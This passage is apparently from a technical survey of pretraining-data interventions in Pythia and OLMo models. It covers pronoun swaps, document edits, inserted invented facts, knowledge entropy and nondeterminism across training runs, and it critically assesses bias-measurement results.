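| Behavior | a | b | Score |
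|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the stereotype | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always answers "her" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always answers "him" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always contradicts the stereotype | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A fall from 0.7 to 0.5 could mean that the model has stopped associating occupations with genders, or that it now outputs "her" regardless of the occupation. Reporting a and b separately would show which happened.

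With balanced items, a score below 0.5 requires b to be larger than a, so the altered 6.9B model would have to choose "her" more often for occupations such as mechanic than for occupations such as librarian. A general shift toward feminine pronouns alone wouldn't produce this result. One possible explanation is that training updates are larger when the model predicts the text badly. A model that predicts "he" after "the mechanic" makes a large error on each altered sentence about a mechanic, but only a small one on "she" after "the librarian". The replay would then have changed predictions most for the male-stereotyped occupations, perhaps enough to reverse the order. Biderman and colleagues count the reversal as a success of the intervention, but a model that prefers anti-stereotypical answers still associates gender with occupation.

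Other edits would separate the possible explanations. The next table gives invented percentages for how often a pronoun near each occupation is feminine.

| Training text | Near "mechanic" | Near "librarian" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 70% |
| Masculine to feminine | 100% | 100% |
| Swap in both directions | 90% | 30% |
| Gender chosen at random for each pronoun | 50% | 50% |

The one-way swap removes the contrast between the two occupations and also makes feminine pronouns more frequent overall. Choosing each pronoun's gender at random would remove the contrast too, but leave both genders equally common. If that edit lowered the bias scores as much as the one-way swap did, removing the link between occupations and pronouns would be the more likely cause of the reduction. If it had little effect, the overall shift toward feminine pronouns would explain most of the reduction. Swapping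 pronouns in both directions would reverse the contrast and test whether the bias also reverses.

There is also evidence that language models represent the two genders asymmetrically. In *Taking a Step Back*, van der Wal (2026), one of the Pythia researchers, studied a small LSTM, an older type of language model, trained on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia text, feminine words near the name of an occupation predicted the real share of women in that occupation better than masculine words did, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.12 in magnitude. The LSTM stored feminine gender mostly in a single number of each word's internal representation, but spread masculine gender more widely.

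van der Wal then removed gender information from these representations in several rounds. The first round sharply reduced the female bias in the representations of occupations but increased the average male bias, and only later rounds reduced both. When he measured bias in the model's comparisons of whole sentences, the first round had the larger effect on male bias instead. He could not fully explain the difference, and his method changed the model's internal numbers instead of its training text. His results therefore don't predict what happened inside Pythia, but they are a good reason to measure female and male stereotypes separately after a one-way edit.

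### The altered text was in a second pass

A further limitation is that the models had already trained on every altered passage once with its original pronouns, because the deduplicated models begin their second pass through the corpus around step 99,000, before either altered stretch. The 21 billion altered tokens amount to about 10% of the deduplicated corpus, and the 63 billion to about 30%. The models also processed all the remaining text in its original wording. The experiment therefore measures the effect of swapping pronouns late in training, after the models have trained on the original text. It does not show how biased the models would be if the corpus had contained feminine pronouns from the start, which is closer to the question Biderman and colleagues set out to answer.

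The first pass could weaken or strengthen the effect of the swap. A model that has partly memorized a sentence with "he" may keep predicting "he" after training on the altered version. But the altered version also produces a larger prediction error, and hence a stronger update, than an unfamiliar sentence would. Larger models generally memorize more of their training text, so the effect of the first pass may also differ by size and add to the apparent interaction between data and model size.

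The models trained on the standard Pile could be used to test this, because their training ended before the first pass was complete and the last 21 billion tokens were therefore not a repeat. Repeating the swap there would show its effect on text that is new to the model, apart from the near-duplicates that this version of the corpus still contains. The low learning rate at the end of training would still limit how much the swapped text could change the model, since by the earlier calculation the last 7% of tokens account for only about 1.3% of the summed learning rate. Even so, such a small share of the training was enough to reverse the 6.9B model's preference.

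### Fine-tuning a finished model instead

Someone who only wants a less biased model may not need a replay. In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a finished model on as few as ten edited examples. They used BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides.

They first looked for sequences in which BERT's confidence differed most between paired words such as "he" and "she", and selected 10, 50 or 100 of them. Then they edited the gendered words in one of three ways. The simplest replaced each word with "person". The second used a neutral equivalent, so "he" became "they" and "schoolgirl" became "schoolkid". The third used a phrase that mentions both genders, so "he" became "he or she" and "boy" became "either girl or boy". Unlike the Pythia swap, these methods don't favor one gender. Finally, they trained BERT on the edited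 words for 30 passes through the examples.

They measured the result with the original CrowS-Pairs and with StereoSet, which reports both a stereotype score and a score for language ability. For both bias scores, 50 is ideal. These are their main results with examples from Wikipedia:

| Training examples | StereoSet stereotype score | Language score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BERT) | 60.3 | 84.2 | 57.3 |
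| 10 with phrases for both genders | 59.4 | 80.3 | 54.6 |
| 100 with phrases for both genders | 58.0 | 78.7 | 54.5 |
| 10 with neutral words | 60.3 | 84.0 | 55.5 |
| 100 with neutral words | 60.8 | 83.6 | 56.5 |

The improvements are small, and the edit that reduced bias the most also reduced language ability the most. The best CrowS-Pairs result corresponds to a change in about seven of 262 sentence pairs. Thakur and colleagues averaged three runs per setting. In a separate comparison with ten examples, the standard deviation on CrowS-Pairs was about three points, as large as the improvement. Their claim that ten examples significantly reduce bias is therefore stronger than these results support.

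The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the edit, because it includes no results for BERT trained on the same examples without changes. Dropout, one of the existing methods tested, randomly switches off parts of the network during training and does not edit any text. It still lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 57.3 to 56.0, so some of the improvement may come from further training of almost any kind. A replay with an unedited control avoids this problem.

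In one variant, BERT's average score was almost ideal despite opposite biases on the two types of sentence pairs. After training on 100 StereoSet examples in which "person" replaced every gendered word, BERT had a CrowS-Pairs score of 50.6%, which combined 43.6% on the pairs classed as stereotypes with 61.5% on those classed as anti-stereotypes. Its perplexity was 1.0, the lowest possible value, which suggests that it had learned to always fill in "person" with complete certainty.

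Fine-tuning also answers a different question from the Pythia experiment. It shows that a small amount of well-chosen text can change a finished model, but correcting a bias this way does not identify the text that caused it. Thakur and colleagues used one model of one size, so they could not test how the effects of data and model size interact. They advise against applying their blunt substitutions to an entire dataset because many of the resulting sentences make no sense, and the Pythia swap applied a similarly blunt rule to billions of tokens.

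### The released models

EleutherAI has published altered models from the experiment, so researchers can examine them without repeating the training. They include *pythia-intervention-6.9b-deduped*, whose preference reversed, and both versions of the 1.4B model. On the model card for the shorter 1.4B replay, EleutherAI recommends using it only to study how gendered pronouns influence a model's behavior.

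No later study appears to have scored these models again. Re-scoring them would fill several gaps in the original results, such as the exact effect of the altered data at each model size and the separate scores for female- and male-stereotyped occupations. Researchers could also run newer bias tests that depend less on a model's ability to follow a multiple-choice question. Re-scoring could not show how much the results vary between training runs, because that requires new replays.

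Before comparing an altered model with its baseline, a researcher should check that both come from the same edition of Pythia. The commit history of EleutherAI's *pythia-intervention-long-1.4b-deduped* (2023) dates the weights to March 9, 2023, and EleutherAI replaced the preliminary Pythia suite with the retrained one on March 31. Biderman and colleagues state that all results in their paper come from the retrained suite, and they may have finished those runs before uploading these weights. But if the weights belong to the preliminary suite, comparing them with the current 1.4B model would mix the effect of swapping pronouns with the effect of a different batch size. Researchers should be able to identify the edition by comparing the weights with both 1.4B baselines, because a model altered only in its last 30,000 steps should be much closer to its own baseline than to the one from the other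 edition.

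## Editing selected documents early in OLMo 2's training

In October 2025, Nadkarni and colleagues published a procedure for editing selected training documents. They start from individual test questions, look for the training documents that might explain the model's answers, and change only those. These edits are narrower than those of Biderman and colleagues, who changed pronouns throughout the last part of Pythia's training text, including in passages unrelated to their bias tests. Nadkarni and colleagues tried their procedure on the 1B and 7B sizes of OLMo 2, within the first 6,000 steps of training, to study gender bias and how the models learn facts.

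### From test items to edited documents

The procedure runs as follows:

```
1. Choose a stretch of training text D₂ between checkpoints M₁ and M₂.
2. Collect the target items: test items on which the model shows
   the behavior at M₂.
3. Find the documents in D₂ that match at least one target item.
4. Edit or replace those documents. Leave everything else in D₂
   as it was, in the same order.
5. Load M₁ with its optimizer state. Train on the original D₂ and,
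   separately, on the edited D₂. Repeat both several times.
6. Compare the two sets of runs on the target items, and then on
   control items (all the test items that are not targets).
```

The hypothesis should determine how researchers select items, match documents and edit them. For example, if the hypothesis is that a model learns France's capital from documents that mention both "France" and "Paris", a document matches if it contains both words, and any edit that separates them is enough. If scores change on the target items but not on the control items, the edit probably did not just damage the model in general.

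In its *OLMo* code repository, the Allen Institute for AI promises a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps. The published checkpoints were too far apart for short experiments, so Nadkarni and colleagues made their own. They continued training the 7B model for 150 steps from steps 2,000 and 3,000, and trained the 1B model from scratch for 10,000 steps on the original batches, saving it every 500 steps.

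Selecting items by their outcome means that some were answered correctly at M₂ only by luck. Even identical replays differ slightly, so a few of these items will come out wrong in any new run. In one of the experiments below, the model had answered every target item correctly at M₂, but repeated runs on the unedited text averaged only 89.8%. Comparing the edited runs with M₂ would have attributed that drop of about ten points to the edit, which is why step 5 includes unedited replays.

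### Pronouns near stereotyped occupations

The gender study uses WinoBias, but with a different question from the Pythia experiment. A typical sentence is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model must identify which person "she" refers to. The sentence is paired with a copy that uses "he" instead, and there are 783 such pairs. The bias score is the model's accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the pronoun contradicts it.

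This version avoids one weakness of the Pythia test. The model chooses between two occupations rather than two pronouns, so a general shift toward "her" would not by itself look like a loss of bias. But a model that ignored the pronouns and named the same person in both sentences would also score zero. Reporting the two accuracies separately would rule this out.

Nadkarni and colleagues targeted the pairs on which the model was right when the pronoun fit the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They then edited every document in D₂ that mentioned an occupation from those pairs. In separate runs, they made all masculine pronouns feminine in documents mentioning male-stereotyped occupations, and all feminine pronouns masculine in documents mentioning female-stereotyped ones. They used a grammar-analysis program to decide whether "his" should become "her" or "hers". The edits included pronouns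 that referred to people other than the one with the occupation, so in an article about a mechanic and his father, the father's pronouns would change too.

| Edit | Model | Steps | Target pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine to feminine | 1B | 5,500 to 6,000 | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Masculine to feminine | 7B | 2,000 to 2,150 | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Feminine to masculine | 1B | 5,500 to 6,000 | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
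| Feminine to masculine | 7B | 2,000 to 2,150 | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Across three runs per condition, average bias fell in all four cases. It fell more in the 1B model, which also showed more bias without the edit. Nadkarni and colleagues plot the scores but do not report their numerical values.

Pythia's pronoun swap went in only one direction, so a general shift toward feminine pronouns could explain part of its result. In OLMo 2, masculine pronouns reduced bias against men in female-stereotyped occupations, and feminine pronouns reduced bias against women in male-stereotyped ones. The edits changed less than 1% of the tokens. Pronouns that appear in the same documents as an occupation evidently contribute to the bias, at least for a model this early in training.

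### Why this does not settle Pythia's size pattern

The swap seemed to have a larger effect in larger Pythia models, but in OLMo 2 the smaller model showed the larger effect. The OLMo 2 comparison changes much more than size, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

The 1B model trained on edited text for 500 steps and the 7B model for only 150, but the amount of text in a step depends on the batch size. In the first stage of training, the 7B model took about 49% as many steps as the 1B model. If both processed a similar amount of text in that stage, a step of the 1B model covers about half as much text as a step of the 7B model, and its 500 steps would contain about 1.6 times as much text as the 7B model's 150. A larger share of the 1B model's text was also altered, so it would have trained on between two and three times as many altered tokens. That difference could explain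 the larger effect on the 1B model even if model size played no role.

The stretches of training also differ, and each model has its own set of target pairs. One of the 7B conditions has only 18 pairs, so a single changed answer moves the bias score by 5.6 points.

Even the difference in starting bias is hard to interpret. At the checkpoint used for selection, the model is by definition right on every stereotyped sentence in the target set and wrong on every other one, so its bias is 100 points at either size. If Nadkarni and colleagues scored their replays on the same pairs, as the procedure implies, a starting score below 100 can only result from answers that changed in the new runs. The 1B model's higher score may therefore reflect more repeatable biased answers rather than stronger stereotypes.

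Testing the interaction properly would require using the same sentence pairs, edited documents and amount of text at both model sizes. Pythia allows this because its models share training batches.

### Facts that link two terms

Nadkarni and colleagues also used the procedure to study how models learn facts. Learning facts is a useful test of the method because the relevant training text is easier to identify for a fact than for a social bias.

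The facts come from ParaRel, a collection of statements such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". The model receives the start of a statement and ranks a list of possible endings. Nadkarni and colleagues used 12 types of relation, including capitals, citizenship and the makers of products. They counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got it right and after which it kept getting it right, up to step 10,000 for the 1B model and step 30,000 for the 7B model. Both models learned most of their facts very early. The 7B model had learned at least 80% of its facts by step 3,000, and the 1B model reached the same share by step 4,000.

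The main edit replaced each document that contained both terms of a target fact with an unrelated document from the next stretch of text. Over 96% of the replacements had the same number of tokens as the original, so the rest of the text stayed in place. A broader edit replaced every document that contained either term. For example, it would remove documents about Greece that never mention Athens. Each result is an average over five runs.

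| Model and steps | Target facts | Documents with both terms | Documents with either term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,500 to 2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1B, 2,500 to 3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7B, 2,000 to 2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7B, 3,000 to 3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

Nadkarni and colleagues found that replacing the documents with both terms lowered accuracy in all four cases, but a lot of learning remained. Accuracy stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common answer for that type of relation. The harsher edit suppressed learning completely but required replacing between 28% and 53% of all tokens.

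They also tried the reverse, moving documents with both terms forward from the next stretch of text. The models then learned some, but not all, of the facts earlier than they otherwise would have.

Scores on the control items barely changed in any of these runs. This supports the claim that the edits had a specific effect, but control items are less sensitive than target items. Many control items test facts that the model had not yet learned, so its accuracy on them could not fall much. Others test facts that it had learned earlier and already answered reliably. The model had only just started getting the target facts right, so any disturbance to training might affect those first. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen documents would have been a stricter control.

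Another of their experiments partly fills that gap. They inserted documents that express the same type of relation about other things, such as the capitals of other countries, instead of unrelated documents. Accuracy on the target facts fell by a similar amount. More text about capitals in general therefore doesn't seem to substitute for text containing the specific pair of terms.

### Exam questions and retrieved documents

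For questions with no obvious pair of terms to search for, Nadkarni and colleagues used two standard search methods. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and its answer, giving rare words more weight. DPR (Dense Passage Retriever) uses neural networks to turn questions and documents into lists of numbers, and ranks documents by how similar their numbers are to the question's. The test questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and from two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ. For each target question, they replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents in the stretch of text. Raising the number to 2,000 made little difference.

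The table gives the percentage of target questions that the models answered correctly, averaged over three runs. The majority baseline is between 25% and 28%.

| Test | Model | Target questions | Original text | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 160 | 89.8 | 76.0 (−13.8) | 86.0 (−3.8) |
| MMLU | 7B | 77 | 84.8 | 46.8 (−38.0) | 57.1 (−27.7) |
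| OpenBookQA | 1B | 47 | 88.7 | 70.2 (−18.5) | 78.0 (−10.7) |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 50 | 78.0 | 65.3 (−12.7) | 70.0 (−8.0) |
| SciQ | 1B | 424 | 89.8 | 48.3 (−41.5) | 59.4 (−30.4) |
| SciQ | 7B | 353 | 80.6 | 50.6 (−30.0) | 55.0 (−25.6) |

BM25 had a larger effect than DPR in every comparison. That may be because it finds more relevant documents, but it also tends to select longer ones. For the 1B model on MMLU, the BM25 documents made up 17.9% of the tokens and the DPR documents 10.9%, even though there were slightly more DPR documents. A comparison that matched the number of tokens would show how much of the difference comes from BM25 selecting more text.

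The data effect does not vary consistently with model size. With BM25, it was 24.2 points larger in the 7B model on MMLU, but 11.5 points larger in the 1B model on SciQ. Converting the scores to log-odds does not change either direction. The 5.8-point difference on OpenBookQA is small enough that it could be due to chance. Testing only on MMLU could have led to the conclusion that larger models depend more on relevant documents, which the SciQ result contradicts.

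Each model was tested on its own set of questions, the ones it had just learned, so these differences are not clean estimates of an interaction. On MMLU, the edited text also came from different stretches of training, steps 1,000 to 1,500 for the 1B model and 2,000 to 2,150 for the 7B model. On SciQ, the edit replaced 15.4% of the documents for the 1B model and 21.3% for the 7B model.

Adding documents gave a more regular result. This time the researchers targeted questions that the models would normally learn in the next stretch of training, and moved the relevant documents earlier.

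| Gain from adding BM25 documents | 1B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +7.8 | +40.1 |
| OpenBookQA | +7.5 | +19.6 |
| SciQ | +26.7 | +47.5 |

The 7B model gained more on all three tests with both DPR and BM25, which is the best sign of an interaction in the study by Nadkarni and colleagues. They suggest that larger models may be easier to improve, as other researchers have found with fine-tuning. The objections about different questions and different stretches of text still apply, but those differences would have to favor the larger model in every comparison to explain its larger gains.

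### What a partial effect means

Accuracy fell to the majority baseline only when the researchers replaced every document containing either term of a fact. If the documents found by the search were the only source of a fact, replacing them should have been enough. The experiments do not separate the several possible reasons why it wasn't.

The models may have partly learned the target facts from text that came before the edited stretch of training. They had answered every target fact incorrectly before that stretch, but scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't show how close they were. If the correct ending already ranked second, a small general improvement could move it to first without another mention of the fact. Repeating the experiment with the relevant documents removed from the first step of training would test this explanation.

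The search also finds the wrong documents. Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge up to 20 matched documents per question. Depending on the test and the search method, GPT-5 judged that 9.8% to 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question and 39.8% to 91.8% were at least on a related topic. For a question about what increases when you squeeze an air-filled balloon (its density), BM25 returned a description of a homemade musical instrument that includes a balloon to squeeze. One of the researchers judged a smaller sample by hand and agreed with GPT-5 only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

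This check covers only irrelevant matches, which waste edits but don't explain why a model still learns the fact. If a model still learns it, the search must have missed documents that contain the answer, but nobody measured how many.

Finally, a model may combine information from separate documents. One page might say that the Louvre is in Paris and another that the Louvre is the most visited museum in France. Neither page says that Paris is the capital or even mentions both terms, but together they link Paris to France. Replacing every document that mentions either term would break such links, which is consistent with the complete loss of learning in that condition. But it would also remove nearly everything the model could have learned about either term, so the result doesn't prove that links across documents matter.

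Developers might try to make a model safer by deleting the documents that state what they don't want it to learn. These experiments suggest that deleting only the documents found by a keyword search may leave much of that learning intact. They can't show how well filtering an entire training corpus would work, because the model had already trained on unedited text before the edited stretch.

### Inserting invented facts

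One way to avoid the problem of earlier text is to use facts that cannot have appeared before. Chang, Park and colleagues did this a year earlier with the original OLMo models in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as a fortieth government of Mars. They chose OLMo because its developers had published everything a replay requires.

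The researchers resumed training the 1B and 7B models from three points, after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Each inserted passage replaced part of a sequence in an otherwise original batch. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, once every 100 steps. Another 40 appeared ten times with new wording each time, and the last 40 appeared once. Training then continued for 1,500 steps without the passages. The whole procedure took about three days on eight A100 processors, or nearly 600 A100-hours.

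Instead of right and wrong answers, Chang and colleagues tracked the log probability of the correct final words in 1,800 test sentences. Some repeated a sentence from a passage, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several sentences. They measured the immediate gain from each insertion and how much of the total gain survived afterward:

```
immediate gain  =  highest ln p within 50 steps  −  ln p just before

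share kept      =  (ln p after t more steps  −  ln p before any insertion)
                   / (peak ln p after last insertion  −  ln p before any insertion)
```

The log probability jumped after each insertion and then slowly declined. With repeated insertions, the gains accumulated faster than the models lost them. Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but the models forgot them faster, and by the end of the measurements the two had about the same effect.

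This supports the idea that earlier text can bring a model close to a correct answer. For the 7B model, the share of the gain it kept fell by 14 to 26 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of steps. From this trend, Chang and colleagues estimated that the gain would vanish after between about 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens, but these totals are rough because they followed it for only about 6 billion. Still, a gain that persists for even a few billion tokens could outlast the few hundred steps that Nadkarni and colleagues edited. Chang and colleagues did not study the first few thousand steps, when a model may forget differently.

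Chang and colleagues' size comparison is more careful than any in the OLMo 2 study. They inserted the same passages into the 1B and 7B models after 500 billion tokens, and trained the smaller model at the larger one's learning rate. The immediate gain in log probability was larger in the 7B model with all three insertion schedules. A difference in learning rate cannot explain this interaction between data and size, but the 1B model had processed about seven times as many tokens per parameter by then, so thoroughness of training remains a possible cause. They also did not check whether the gain changed what the models wrote.

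The models did not absorb facts any better after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion. To check whether the falling learning rate was hiding an improvement, Chang and colleagues retrained the three 7B checkpoints at the same constant rate, with smaller batches, and again found none. They conclude that a larger model gains more from each mention of a fact, while longer training helps mainly by supplying more mentions.

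Because each schedule had its own passages, three experiments could run at once. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) extend the idea to ten experiments in a single training run of 210 billion tokens, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. This saves a great deal of computing as long as the experiments do not interfere with each other. The accompanying software, *Pretrain Experiments*, can resume training from a checkpoint and insert text at exact positions. It supports both OLMo 2 and the newer Olmo 3.

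### Whether older checkpoints learn less

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, reached a less favorable conclusion about late training. Their explanation depends on how a model stores information. In each layer, one component computes its output as a weighted sum of many stored vectors, which they treat as memories. They define knowledge entropy from the average weight cᵢ, ignoring its sign, that each memory i receives over a sample of text:

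```
pᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + ... + cₘ)
entropy of a layer = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ
```

Knowledge entropy is the sum of the entropies of all layers. It is high when the model uses many memories about equally and low when it relies on a few. It fell steadily during training in both the 1B and 7B versions of the original OLMo. Kim and colleagues suspected that, as a result, new information would keep overwriting the same few memories.

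To test this, they continued training from several checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, mixed with 130 invented passages from an expanded version of the set by Chang and colleagues. The abstracts replaced the original text and the learning rate followed a new schedule, so this was not a replay of the original training. The table shows how much the 1B model's log probabilities for the invented facts improved and how much of its score on six ordinary tests it lost.

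| Starting step | 118,000 | 369,000 | 554,000 | 738,000 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement, learning rate 0.0004 | 25.2% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| Loss on other tests, learning rate 0.0004 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 19.5% |
| Improvement, learning rate 0.0001 | 21.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| Loss on other tests, learning rate 0.0001 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 7.3% |

At the higher learning rate, later checkpoints learned less and forgot more. At the lower rate, learning no longer declined, and the final checkpoint learned slightly more than the earliest one. Later checkpoints still forgot more, but the amounts forgotten were much smaller.

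The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement with Chang and colleagues. The 1B model was using a rate of almost exactly 0.0004 after 168 billion tokens, but the rate had fallen to 0.00023 by 1.5 trillion tokens and kept falling. Restarting at 0.0004 therefore barely changes the rate for an early checkpoint but is a disruptive increase for a late one. With batches 16 times as large, the final checkpoint nearly collapsed, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the learning rate had risen too quickly.

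The researchers have some direct evidence for their explanation. When they strengthened the less active half of the final model's memories before training it further, it learned more and forgot less. It still did worse than a checkpoint from the middle of training with similar knowledge entropy, so entropy can't be the only cause.

The 7B model showed the same decline in learning and the same rise in forgetting, but Kim and colleagues do not estimate how the trend depends on size. In Pythia 1.4B, which belongs to a different model family, knowledge entropy also fell, but the ability to learn new facts improved during training. They think this is because Pythia was trained on only about a tenth as much text as OLMo, so its training stopped before the decline begins.

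## How much identical runs differ, and how reliable the bias tests are

Training the same model twice on the same text produces two different models, because the initial weights vary between runs, the batches usually come in a different order, and the processors add numbers in a different sequence. A change in a bias score is evidence for a data effect only if it is larger than the differences between such runs. The tests add more uncertainty, because a score from a few dozen sentence pairs can move by several points when a handful of answers change.

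### Why replays of the same batches differ

A replay from a checkpoint fixes both the weights and the batches, so only the arithmetic can vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are two apart, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because rounding removes each 1 in turn, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

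The order of the additions depends on how the software divides the work. According to *CertiSum* (2026), training programs split sums across processors in several ways at once, and again among the units inside each processor. Replaying a 128-processor run on eight processors therefore changes the order of additions in many sums. Even on the same machines, the order can vary because some operations add results in whatever order the processor's threads finish, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). The problem may get worse as developers adopt smaller number formats, since *CertiSum* found training in a 4-bit format more sensitive to the division of work than training in bfloat16.

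These tiny differences can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to a very different final model.

When Nadkarni and colleagues repeated OLMo 2's training on the same batches from the same state, they got different results each time, which they attribute to distributing the training across processors. Each value in the table is the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of results on the target questions across three unedited replays.

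| Test | 1B model, 500 steps | 7B model, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points (160 questions) | 3.7 points (77 questions) |
| OpenBookQA | 2.0 points (47 questions) | 4.9 points (50 questions) |
| SciQ | 1.4 points (424 questions) | 2.5 points (353 questions) |

Part of this variation comes from the choice of questions. The models had only just learned to answer them, so many answers could probably have been either right or wrong. With 50 questions, each answer is worth two points. Scores on a complete benchmark would probably vary less.

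The 7B model's scores varied more on all three tests, but three runs are too few to show that larger models are noisier. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 2 points from three runs is compatible with a true value between about 1 and 12.6. In the experiments that moved relevant documents forward, one set of three unedited replays had a standard deviation of exactly zero and another had one of 5.4 points.

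### Removing the rounding differences

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish deterministic computation, which gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducible computation, which gives the same bits on any supported hardware. An experiment that runs its own unedited control needs only determinism, which most machine-learning software offers as an option. Open-1B needs reproducibility so that outsiders can check that the published model came from the stated data.

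Even when numbers are added in a fixed order, results can differ between processors. Some compute a × b + c in one instruction and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. Some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. On a single machine with eight processors, Donaghy and colleagues' reproducible 16-bit code was about 12 times slower than ordinary software. With 8-bit arithmetic, it was about 7 times slower.

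Faster methods exist when the hardware stays the same. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed from fixing the order of addition in software that runs finished models. It also describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. For 4-bit numbers, *CertiSum* explores keeping enough digits during each sum to make the result exact in any order.

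Repeated runs are still needed when training is deterministic. Two unedited replays are then identical, but editing even one word slightly changes every later update, and that difference can grow just as a rounding error does. If the edited model scores three points lower, the drop may come from the content of the edit or from chance variation that any small change could have caused.

Researchers can separate the effect of an edit from chance variation by repeating both the edited and unedited branches with a harmless change, such as reordering the sequences within each batch. Reordering leaves the exact gradient unchanged but alters the rounding. The differences among the unedited repeats show how much scores vary by chance.

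### Fifty small Pythia runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the best source on variation across complete runs. It adds nine runs with new seeds to the existing run for each of five small Pythia models (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), giving 50 runs in total and about 7,000 new checkpoints. All the runs use the standard Pile and Pythia's original settings. The seed changes both the initial weights and the batches. Because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order.

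Runs with different seeds had similar accuracy on ordinary tests but disagreed on many individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with the original one using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa was about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there.

Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model were exceptions, with a jump in prediction error during training and unusually low final accuracy. A researcher with only one baseline run could have used one of these by chance and mistaken its poor scores for an effect of model size. Researchers can catch such a run by checking the record of its prediction error. The weights of these two runs also showed abnormal development well before their test scores fell.

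The study includes three tests related to gender. One checks grammatical agreement, one is the gender part of CrowS-Pairs, and one measures whether a model prefers words such as "man" to "woman" in simple sentences. Bias scores varied widely between seeds. van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable tests, for example ones with few or poorly written items, rather than real differences in bias between the runs. They show the spread only in graphs.

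A rough calculation supports their suspicion. Suppose that two runs are equally biased, that each prefers the stereotyped sentence in about half the pairs, and that they agree as well as on the science questions. A kappa of 0.5 then means that they give the same answer for 75% of the pairs. The original CrowS-Pairs has 262 pairs about gender, so the runs disagree on about 65 of them, and chance decides which run gives the stereotyped answer each time:

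```
standard deviation of the difference between two runs = √65 / 262  = 3.1 points
standard deviation of one run's score                 = 3.1 / √2   = 2.2 points
```

Scores from runs with the same underlying bias would still scatter by about 2 points. To check for real differences as well, researchers could randomly split the sentence pairs in half. If the seeds that score high on one half also score high on the other, the runs do differ in whatever the test measures.

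### Separating initial weights from data order

The release also includes six more 160M models. Three were meant to differ from the original only in data order, and three only in initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the second group does not match its description. These models have their own random weights at step 0, but at step 1 they have exactly the weights of the original Pythia-160M. They also received the same batches in the same order, so they are nearly repeats of the original run.

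These models are not exact repeats. The first saved update to their weights has a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original's. Tang and colleagues point out that the first training step has a learning rate of zero but still changes Adam's running averages. The averages may therefore have started with a gradient from the discarded weights. That makes these models a poor measure of rounding noise alone, too.

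The error may affect *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which uses the published models to study how different kinds of text contribute to training and suggests that data order may matter somewhat more than initial weights. If its runs meant to differ only in initial weights are the mislabeled ones, the paper compared nearly identical runs with runs on reordered data, which would be expected to vary more.

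Tang and colleagues trained two new models that actually have the same data order but different initial weights. They used these in a study of subliminal learning, in which one model (the teacher) passes a preference to another (the student) through seemingly unrelated text. They trained a teacher to prefer a certain animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a student on those numbers. They then measured how much more probability the student gave to the animal's name than a control student did.

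| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Changing either the initial weights or the data order greatly weakened the transfer, and changing the initial weights weakened it more. Both therefore affect the finished network. The experiment does not show which one changes a bias score more, and nobody has yet published that comparison with correctly labeled runs.

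### How many runs an interaction needs

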